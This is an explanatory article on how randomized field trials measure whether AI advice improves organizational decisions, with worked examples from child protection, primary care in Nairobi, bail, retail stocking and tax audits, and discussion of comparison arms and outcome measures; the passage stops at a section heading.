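# Randomized Field Trials of AI Advice in Organizational Decisions

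## AI advice, human decisions, and why a trial is needed

A randomized field trial of AI advice is an experiment inside a working organization. Randomly chosen staff or cases receive an AI system's recommendations, and researchers compare decisions made with and without the recommendations, along with their consequences. Organizations now use such systems to help choose whom to hire, which cases to investigate, what to stock and how to treat a patient. A person usually makes the final decision, which the AI may change a lot, a little or not at all. A trial is needed to find out whether the AI's advice improves these decisions.

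An AI adviser recommends a decision, or predicts an outcome the decision depends on, and a person makes the final choice. For example, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a Colorado county where teams of social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A statistical model uses the household's records, especially its past contact with child protection, to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. A higher score means the agency is more likely to place the child in foster care within two years. Someone reads the score aloud, and the team discusses the case and decides whether to investigate.

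Other advisers are language models, which read and write ordinary text. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built into its medical records. Each time a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the model checks what has been entered so far. It returns green for no concern, yellow for a comment the clinician may open, or red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before going on. One red warning helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

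Unlike automation, advice takes effect only when a person acts on it. An automated version of the Colorado score would send an investigator to every family above some cut-off. The county could not have used the score that way because state law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even in a family with no history, and the model never receives the current allegation. An override is a final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. It may correct a bad recommendation or reject a good one, so a manager learns little about quality from counting overrides.

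### Why the AI's accuracy does not settle its value

Under automation the AI's error rate becomes the organization's error rate. Under advice there is a step in between, and for a yes-or-no decision with a right answer the arithmetic of that step is short. Advice improves a decision where the person alone would be wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches. It does damage where the person alone would be right, the AI is wrong, and the person switches anyway. The switch rate is the share of cases in which a person changes an initial answer to match the AI's. So:

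gain in accuracy = (share of cases with person wrong, AI right) × (switch rate there) − (share of cases with person right, AI wrong) × (switch rate there)

Suppose the person is wrong and the AI is right in 20% of cases, and the person switches to the AI's answer in half of them. In another 8%, the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the person switches in 40% of those. Advice then raises the person's accuracy by 0.20 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points. If both are right in 62% of cases and both are wrong in the remaining 10%, the person alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI alone in 82%, and the person with advice in 76.8%.

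That result includes two kinds of loss. Underreliance is rejecting advice that would have improved the decision, and here it forgoes 10 points. Overreliance is accepting advice that makes the decision worse, and it loses 3.2 points. Some researchers define overreliance more broadly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice, including cases where the person would have been wrong anyway and the advice did no harm.

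An accuracy test on past cases can establish the 82% and, with records of what staff decided, the 20% and the 8%. It cannot establish the switch rates, which matter a great deal. The table below varies only those rates and keeps the person and the AI the same.

| Switch rate when the AI alone is right | Switch rate when the AI alone is wrong | Gain in points | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
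| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 76.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 82.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 86.4% |

In the second row, the AI is 12 points more accurate than the person, but its advice does not improve the person's decisions. In the third, the person accepts whatever the AI advises. Only the last row shows complementarity, in which a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone. This is a demanding standard, since a person who still accepts 40% of the bad advice would have to accept more than 76% of the good advice to meet it.

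The potential for complementarity depends on how much people's mistakes differ from the AI's, which overall accuracy does not show. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared committees of three people with a language model on 3,957 questions. Their accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for the committees and 65.3% for the model, but only the model was right on 15.5% of the questions and only the committee on 12.7%. A committee would gain 2.8 points by always copying the model, but 15.5 points if it knew when to copy it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that assistance brought smaller gains on the task where the AI's errors correlated most with people's. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that an AI whose performance people can predict may serve them better than a slightly more accurate one.

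People can switch to an AI's answer about as often when it is wrong as when it is right. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists fifteen cases that participants had to classify as cancer or benign. Advice raised average accuracy on all twelve cases where the AI was right and lowered it on all three where the AI was wrong, in one of them from 86% to 46%. Across all fifteen cases, participants averaged about 53% alone and 67% with advice, while the AI scored 80%. Running the formula backwards on those averages gives a switch rate of about 52% both where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Three cases are few, but these results suggest that participants gained because the AI was usually right, rather than because they could recognize correct advice.

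All of this assumes that advice changes a decision only where the person and the AI disagree. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two options, the pair may settle on an answer that neither first proposed. Advice can also redirect attention. The Colorado teams with access to the score shifted investigations toward children in greater danger without investigating high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score reduced the effort teams spent searching through family history and left more for the new allegation. Comparing whole groups with and without advice captures this shift, which a count of switched decisions would have missed.

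### What random assignment fixes

Comparing results with last year's is the easiest way to assess AI advice, but a poor one, because other things change too. Before Penda Health tried language models, it built rule-based reminders into its medical records, and within twelve months adherence to guidelines was over 90%, against a national baseline of 40%. Korom and colleagues credit the reminders together with other quality efforts that ran at the same time, and nobody can now separate their effects. New staff or a different season's illnesses can also affect adherence.

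Comparing users with non-users over the same months avoids the calendar problem but introduces a worse one, because clinicians may choose when to use the advice. Penda's first language-model adviser responded only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. If they clicked when a case puzzled them, visits with advice could contain more errors than visits without it, even if the advice was good. If the most careful clinicians clicked most, the advice would look better than it was. Researchers can adjust for factors in the records, such as the patient's age, but records seldom include how puzzled or careful the clinician was.

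With random assignment, who gets advice does not depend on anything else about the people or cases involved. On average, both groups get the same proportion of puzzling cases and careful staff, and they are also balanced on traits that nobody thought to measure. Chance differences remain, but statisticians know how large those are likely to be. Researchers often run a balance test, which checks whether characteristics recorded beforehand predict the assignment. In Colorado, the test found no sign that they did (its p-value was 0.74, where a value near zero would have been a warning).

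A courtroom experiment shows why AI advice should be tested against decisions made without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a random subset of hearings. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the hearings where the judge saw it and 30.1% of those where the judge did not. Without the second group, the tool could have been credited with all the agreement in the first. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and the judge's rate of misclassification did not change.

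The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between a trial's groups, called arms, as they were assigned, whether or not people used the advice. This keeps the comparison random, because dropping the people who ignored the advice would bring back the volunteer problem. In the Colorado trial, consulting the score was voluntary, and the teams' notes record a score in 73% of the cases where one was available. Across all cases, access to the score lowered an index of harm, built from children's later hospital visits, by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual unit of spread). For cases in which teams used the score, Grimon and Mills estimate a reduction of 0.07, roughly 0.05 divided by 0.73.

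Both figures come from one trial, but they measure different effects. An agency deciding whether to offer a voluntary tool needs the 0.05. Someone who wants to know what happens when a team looks at the score needs the 0.07, but must also assume that access alone does nothing for a team that never looks and that the notes do not undercount use. If teams looked more often than they wrote down, 0.07 is too high. The exact quantity that a trial is meant to estimate is called its estimand. Researchers should state it before they analyze the data, because afterwards it is tempting to prefer the larger figure.

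Any such estimate needs a margin of error, such as a 95% confidence interval. If a trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of Penda's language-model adviser. The odds of treatment failure with the adviser were 0.77 times the odds without it, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The data are thus consistent with anything from a 45% cut in the odds to an 8% rise. The result is not statistically significant, but it falls far short of showing that the advice had no effect.

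### Laboratory tasks, staged tasks and live decisions

Researchers can randomize students in a laboratory just as they can randomize clinicians in a clinic, and much of what people believe about AI advice comes from the laboratory. In laboratory and online experiments, researchers control the task, the advice and its label, so they can isolate one cause at a time. But the participants usually have no experience of the work and no stake beyond a small bonus. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

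The field takes its vocabulary from two laboratory findings. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five laboratory and online studies in which people forecast the success of business students or the air traffic of US states. Participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often, even though it beat the human forecasters in every study. The term "algorithm appreciation" comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which reports six experiments. In one, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, were advised that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when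 told it came from other people.

The two papers conflict less than their titles do. Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people see a model err, and Logg and colleagues note that participants in those studies who had not seen any forecasts chose the model more often than the human. A later meta-analysis of 163 studies, summarized in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human. These findings do not establish what a caseworker with a score and a full list of families will do.

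Trials with professionals on staged tasks are closer to real decisions. The participants do the job for a living, but the cases are old or invented and nobody acts on the answers. Expertise can change the result. When Logg and colleagues gave their tasks to national security professionals who make forecasts regularly, the professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. A staged task also lets researchers pick cases with known answers and plant wrong advice on purpose, which would be indefensible with real patients. But it cannot reproduce the pressure of people waiting or the knowledge that a mistake could hurt someone.

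In trials on live decisions, the choices people make take effect. Penda's clinicians were free to accept, modify or disregard the adviser's comments during ordinary consultations, with no extra incentive to use them. Agweyu and colleagues note that language models had already matched or exceeded health workers on some written case descriptions, but in the clinics the effect on treatment failure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Live trials give the strongest evidence on whether advice improves an organization's decisions, though their results generalize less well. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of the experimental economics, cautions that a field estimate may depend on the particular population, organization and task, and on who chose to use the AI.

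## Choosing what AI-assisted decisions are compared with

Staff with AI advice can do better than staff without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Whether the advice counts as a success depends on the comparison, so anyone planning a trial has to choose that first. The four main arms are a person deciding alone, the AI deciding alone, a person with the AI's advice, and a person with a cheaper aid, such as a checklist.

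### The question behind each pair of arms

Suppose people deciding alone are right in 70% of cases, the AI alone in 80%, and people with the AI's advice in 76%. Suppose also that a one-page checklist, which costs almost nothing, would raise the accuracy of people deciding without the AI to 75%.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Difference in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | Should staff get the advice? | +6 points |
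| Person with AI, against AI alone | Should staff be able to override it? | −4 points |
| AI alone, against person alone | If only one of them can decide, which should it be? | +10 points |
| Person with AI, against person with checklist | Is the AI worth its extra cost? | +1 point |

Staff who receive the AI's advice make 76% of decisions correctly. For an agency that must leave decisions to its staff, this is a gain of 60 correct decisions per thousand over staff working without the advice, although the checklist would have provided 50 of those 60. A retailer that is free to automate loses 40 correct decisions per thousand if it lets staff overrule the AI. Both readings of the 76% are correct because the two organizations have different alternatives.

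The 4-point loss is the net effect of overrides. Suppose only the AI is right in 18% of cases and only the person is right in 8%. If people wrongly override the AI in half of the 18%, accuracy falls by 9 points, and if they rightly override it in 5 of the 8, accuracy rises by 5. A comparison with the AI alone measures only the combined effect, and some kinds of override may be worth keeping even when that effect is negative.

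The choice of comparison also affects how large the trial must be. If cases are independent, a trial using a 5% significance level needs about 860 cases per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point gain. It needs about 1,700 per arm for the 4-point loss and about 29,000 for the 1-point advantage over the checklist, so a trial planned around the 6-point gain will be far too small for the checklist comparison.

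AI advice can be compared with a cheaper, ordinary aid, like the business guide that control firms received in a trial in Kenya. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested such an aid alongside automation in Peruvian environmental enforcement, where managers assign cases to analysts. The trial replaced some of the managers' assignments with automated ones and separately randomized which cases came with a suggested completion date. Automated assignment reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, because managers had been matching complex cases to experienced analysts and automation disrupted this matching. The suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. A trial of the automation alone would not have shown the agency that a much simpler aid worked.

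### When the AI cannot decide alone

The law sometimes rules out an AI-alone arm. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) point to two European rules in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation regulates decisions that rely solely on automated processing, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Neither forbids every automated decision, so whether a trial can include an AI-alone arm depends on what is being decided and for whom. Colorado's law, for example, kept the county from deciding by risk score alone.

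In other settings, an arm in which the AI decides alone is legal but makes no sense. Penda Health's language model comments on what a clinician has entered, so without a clinician it has nothing to comment on. Sometimes the AI could decide alone, but nobody is willing to let it do so across the whole business.

Researchers can get around this in two ways. If the right answer to past cases is known regardless of what anyone decided, they can calculate how the AI would have scored. This is easy for loans that have already been repaid or defaulted. It is much harder for bail, because nobody learns how a detained person would have behaved if released. The Dane County researchers therefore needed special statistical methods to compare the judge alone, the algorithm alone, and the judge with the algorithm. The other way is to let staff decide as usual and then ignore their overrides of the AI in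 a random subset of cases.

### Two trials in spare-parts retailing

An American car-parts retailer took the second route. Its AI tool forecast demand for each product in each store and flagged weak sellers for removal. The merchants responsible for the stock rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The retailer wanted to know whether the merchants were acting out of pride or had information the tool lacked.

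*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month trial involving more than 30,000 products. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, whatever the merchant had decided, and followed the merchant in the rest. The main analysis used the roughly 4,400 products that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores.

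The merchants' overrides lowered profit by 5.77% overall. They raised profit by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market, but lost money on mature and declining products, which make up most car parts. The evidence for the growth-stage gain is stronger, because it was significant at the 1% level in all the robustness checks, while the overall loss was significant only at the 10% level in most of them.

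The researchers' explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from, while merchants have other sources of information. Dealers handle repairs while a car is under warranty, and they buy from the same manufacturers that supply the retailer. Merchants talk to those manufacturers often and hear early which parts are selling.

This trial had no arm in which merchants worked without the tool, so it measures the value of the merchants' veto, not of the tool itself. It also doesn't count what the retailer might save if merchants stopped reviewing thousands of recommendations.

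In the second trial, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) compared two groups of products. An inventory algorithm made the stocking decisions for both groups, but in one group merchants could first adjust the demand forecast it used. Adjustments raised profit by an average of 4.92% over full automation. The trial covered 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 454,252 observations, according to the paper's web appendix.

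The appendix also shows when such an adjustment can help. Call the algorithm's forecast error ε and the merchant's adjustment η. The error after the adjustment is ε + η, and its variance is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Having people revise forecasts adds noise, var(η). The covariance is negative when merchants tend to revise downward where the algorithm was too high and upward where it was too low. The variance of the forecast error falls only if the covariance is below −½ var(η). Merchants who know something useful can therefore still make forecasts worse if they also make enough unfounded changes. In this trial var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181, so the variance of the error fell by about 1,768.

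### Does the point of intervention explain the difference?

It may be better for people to edit an algorithm's inputs and leave its outputs alone. One plausible reason is that a merchant who has heard that a new brake part is selling well can put that into the forecast, and the algorithm can still work out which of several thousand stores should carry the part.

Product life cycle alone does not explain why the two trials had different results, though the mix of products is the obvious alternative explanation. Only 521 of the products in the second trial, about 3%, were in the growth stage. Merchants' adjustments in that trial also raised profit on established products with high margins, whereas overrides of mature and declining products lost money in the first trial.

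But the established products in the two trials differed. The first trial included only products that the tool had flagged as weak sellers. In the second, the top fifth of products by gross margin accounted for 97% of the net benefit. Adjustments had no detectable effect on profit for established products with low margins, and they reduced profit in three of the lower tenths of the full product range. If the first trial's products resembled these low-margin products, merchants might have done badly wherever they intervened.

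The permitted changes differed too. In the first trial, a merchant could override the tool only by keeping a product it recommended removing, which meant betting that the product would sell better than predicted. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, an analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, found that upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically improved them. Optimism could therefore have produced the first trial's loss even if the point of intervention had no effect. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports a similar upward tendency at another auto-parts retailer, or possibly the same one, where only 7% of managers' overrides for company-owned stores were downward.

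Editing inputs does not reliably help either. Across those six studies, adjustments improved accuracy and bias for just over half of products. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes an analysis of 30 million forecasts for a European grocery retailer in which planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average. These studies measured accuracy rather than profit and did not randomize who could adjust, so they are weaker evidence than the trial. They are still a good reason not to expect 4.92% elsewhere.

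Managers can also increase profit by overriding an algorithm's outputs. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets a discount for each product, and category managers can replace it with a deeper one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked some of these changes at random. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the business risk, it included only changes that a company metric predicted would do relatively badly, and blocking those raised profit. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every change in that experiment reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Among the changes that the metric predicted would do well, the managers' changes increased profit.

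I would not put much weight on the input–output distinction until someone tests it by randomizing whether merchants edit the forecast or the final decision for the same products. Zalando's finding may be more useful to a manager, because a company that can predict which overrides will fail does not have to accept or forbid them all.

### Advice that a banker can change before a customer sees it

Sometimes an employee may change advice before giving it to a customer, who may then ignore it. Yang and colleagues studied both steps at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans.

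The researchers first trained a model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right on 73% of loans not used in training. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, once unaided and once after seeing the model's risk rating, and could earn €10 for a correct recommendation in each round. Because the outcomes of these loans were already known, the researchers could also score the AI alone on the same cases.

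The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. On average they were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise quality. This conclusion is a little strong for 27 bankers, because the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly an 8-point loss to a 2-point gain, and a bank would care about an 8-point loss.

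The second stage was a randomized trial with customers who visited two branches. Each decided whether to invest in ten loans, received advice, and decided again. One group received the AI's advice, and another received advice that bankers had produced with the AI. A third group received the bankers' advice with no mention of the AI. The analysis covers 130 customers.

Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The content of the advice does not explain this, because on the four loans where both versions were identical, customers still followed the advice 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without. Hiding the AI's part made no significant difference, which suggests that customers were responding to the banker rather than to the idea of two advisers checking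 each other. The banker's effect was clearest for riskier loans, at 21 points.

Customers in the banker-with-AI group also had payoffs about 45% higher. The direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size. The estimate uses the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives very small payoffs a lot of influence, and every customer saw the same ten loans. Seven of the ten recommendations were correct in both versions. Yang and colleagues warn that with a worse model, a banker's involvement could just as easily have persuaded customers to follow advice that lost them money.

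When a customer makes the final decision, the comparison has to include that decision. A bank that compared only the accuracy of the advice would have found no reason to pay for the bankers.

### Tax inspectors against an algorithm

A trial in Senegal compared tax inspectors with an algorithm but did not test the two together. Inspectors there had discretion over which firms to audit, which let them use what they knew about local businesses but also gave them room to discriminate. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which inspectors selected half of the country's annual audit program and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half.

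The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors', detected 47% less evasion, cost more relative to the evasion they found, and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and they point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limited data.

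The 47% figure should be treated with care because it has changed considerably between drafts. An earlier abstract by Brockmeyer reported that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower. A later version by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89%. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a World Bank check of the revised paper, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced every exhibit in the paper's main section. Their check shows that the code produces the published numbers, but it doesn't show which way of analyzing the data is best. The lower rate of completed audits appears in every version.

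That lower rate also complicates the comparison, because staff still have to carry out the audits that the algorithm selects. If an audit that never happens counts as zero evasion detected, the algorithm's score falls whenever staff neglect its cases, even when the algorithm chose them well. The result is then useful for describing what the tax office would get from adopting the algorithm with its present staff, but it doesn't measure how well the algorithm picks firms.

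Another Senegalese experiment had the opposite result. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, varied how far officials or algorithms determined property values for tax, and compared the results with valuations by real estate assessors. They attribute the gaps in performance to officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion, and regard algorithms as a promising way to expand the tax base. The officials valuing houses in Dakar had little information on prices, whereas inspectors may know a good deal about which firms cheat.

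### Reviews of experiments with all three arms

The best-known attempt to find a general pattern, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, as MIT Sloan reports. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Combining them led to losses on decision tasks and significantly greater gains on content-creation tasks. Combinations tended to gain when people alone outperformed the AI, and to lose when the AI alone outperformed people.

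This finding does not mean that people and AI should not work together, though some readers took it that way. The 0.23 is a shortfall against the better of the two alone, which corresponds to the −4 in the example above. An organization that cannot automate is interested in the gain over people alone, the +6. The studies also date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most of today's language models. The sample included only studies with an AI-alone arm, which excludes many of the settings where the law or the nature of the work keeps a person in charge.

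Later work has qualified the average more than it has overturned it. Berger, Rieger and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same studies and emphasized whether people get the chance to learn. This makes sense, because someone who never finds out which recommendations were wrong is unlikely to learn when to override them. In medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked at studies that tested clinicians alone, a language model alone, and the two together. They found that clinicians with the model did not always outperform the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, and recommend preregistered trials at several centers, within clinicians' real workflows.

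## Choosing an outcome that shows whether decisions improved

A trial with the right comparison arms can still measure the wrong outcome. An organization that gives its staff an AI adviser wants results such as healthier patients, safer children or higher profit. These results are often rare or slow to appear, so researchers tend to measure something easier. The table ranks five kinds of outcome, starting with the one furthest from what the organization wants.

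| Outcome | Example from a clinic | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | How often clinicians open the adviser's comments | Whether anyone acts on the advice, or people are just meeting a quota |
| Agreement with the AI | Share of warnings that clinicians resolve | Whether the AI was right |
| Expert rating of the written record | Physicians read the notes and mark errors | Symptoms the clinician missed, and better writing that passes for better care |
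| Comparison with independently established truth | A laboratory test shows whether the patient had malaria | Conditions nobody tested for, and whether the right decision helped |
| Final result | The patient recovers, or comes back still ill | Benefits that are small, late or lost in chance variation |

The outcomes lower in the table are closer to the goal, but they cost more to collect and usually need more cases. Sometimes they are missing. For example, an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Even when the truth is known, greater accuracy does not always mean a better result, since a more accurate sales forecast does not always bring more profit.

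### Usage and agreement

Usage is the easiest outcome to collect because the software records it, but people can easily inflate it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. The assistant answered questions using the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, so it was more a research aid than an adviser on particular decisions. After a month, 14.8% of employees had tried it. The company then required 200 queries a month and fined people who repeatedly fell short. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant.

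The researchers used the text and time of every query to see how employees were meeting the target. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. About 31% of queries were unrelated to work or repeated one the same employee had already sent that month. Daily activity more than doubled toward the end of the month.

In July, headquarters cut the target to 100 in an informal memo, which branches interpreted differently. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched at once, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Gong and colleagues compared the change in branches that had switched with the change over the same months in branches that had not (a difference-in-differences design). The lower target reduced usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average, and repeated or off-task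 queries made up about 90% of the drop. Among sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7%.

This evidence comes from a staggered change, not a randomized trial. Branches that act quickly on a memo may differ from those that wait for written instructions. Trends before the switch were similar, which is reassuring, but employees in the branches that switched had been averaging 88 queries a month, against 67 in the others, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.20). The sales result also rests on staff in only eight branches. The study is convincing about how people game a quota, but less convincing about how much a lower quota affects sales.

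A count of queries also does not show whether anyone used the answers. Agreement with the AI is a better indicator of use, and Penda Health's managers based their main measure on it. Korom and colleagues call it the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the adviser's last check of at least one part of the record still gave a red warning. Penda also ran the model silently for clinicians who had no access to it, so it could calculate the rate for both groups. At first the rate was 35–40% in both. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the adviser and told each one how they ranked against their peers. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

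Physicians who read the records found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment warning was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The color therefore partly reflects treatment quality, but it had no clear relationship with errors in the choice of tests. Clinicians who are ranked by their warning colors also have a reason to write whatever turns the warning green.

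A later review of 1,000 red warnings shows that an agreement rate can be a poor measure of decision quality. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan family physicians assess the warnings, and the panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Counting full and partial adherence as agreement gives a rate of 77%, but the panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. At least 484 of the unjustified responses therefore came from clinicians who followed the advice at least in part.

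### Expert ratings of the written record

Penda's 2025 quality-improvement study relied mainly on expert ratings. It covered about 40,000 visits between January and April, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had the adviser. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, recruited 108 physicians to read a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the adviser. The physicians scored each record from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

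In the main study period, clinicians with the adviser made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The 13% is a relative reduction. Judging from the published figures, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%.

About a quarter of the sampled visits had two physician raters, who often disagreed about whether the treatment contained an error. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the raters are blinded, random disagreement does not favor either arm, but it makes a real effect harder to detect.

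A more serious difficulty is that the adviser reads the notes and prompts clinicians to complete them. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the adviser and 490 without. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only started recording the answers when prompted would appear to have improved. Errors fell most in history-taking, where fuller notes most directly affect the ratings. But better record-keeping cannot easily explain the whole improvement, because raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions, and prescriptions are recorded however brief the note is.

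Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the records. Treatment errors fell by 22% and 19% in the models' ratings, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest this may be due to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had spent weeks revising their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and then other models from the same company graded those notes. The models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, but both were judging what the notes contained and could be wrong about the patient.

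Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits. In the adviser group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Fewer than 40% of patients responded, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which was another reason to want a trial led by other researchers, with patients' health as its main outcome.

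### Better notes and an uncertain effect on patients

Agweyu and colleagues ran that trial between April and July 2025 at 16 Penda clinics. They randomized 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, 52 to have the adviser and 51 to work without it. These officers saw the 9,691 enrolled patients. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in telephoned on days 3 and 14, and two physicians, also blinded, judged each reported event.

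The notes improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the adviser as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the adviser (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08, as reported earlier).

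The percentages suggest slightly more failures with the adviser, while the adjusted ratio suggests fewer. Both are correct, but the raw counts, which give an odds ratio of about 1.08, combine clinics that divided their patients very differently between the two arms. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the adviser arm and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied most of the adviser's patients, the adviser will look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

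| | Failures without adviser | Failures with adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The adviser reduces the failure rate at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most patients treated with its advice came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted model largely removes the problem by letting each clinic and clinician have a different underlying failure rate. The estimates favored the adviser at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it may seem because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average across clinics.

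The adjusted figure deserves more weight than the raw one, provided the researchers committed to the adjustment before seeing the results. When they also adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and diagnosis and the clinician's experience, the ratio fell to 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03. The ratio from the same trial can therefore range from 0.72 to 1.08, depending on the analysis.

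The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The 95% interval rules out a reduction that large, but not a reduction of a quarter. They estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. They reasonably call any benefit probably modest, but a modest benefit can still be worth having. Running the model cost about 4 cents a patient, or $40 per 1,000. If the adviser prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, that is about $8 per failure prevented, not counting setup or staff time.

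### How rare outcomes increase the size of a trial

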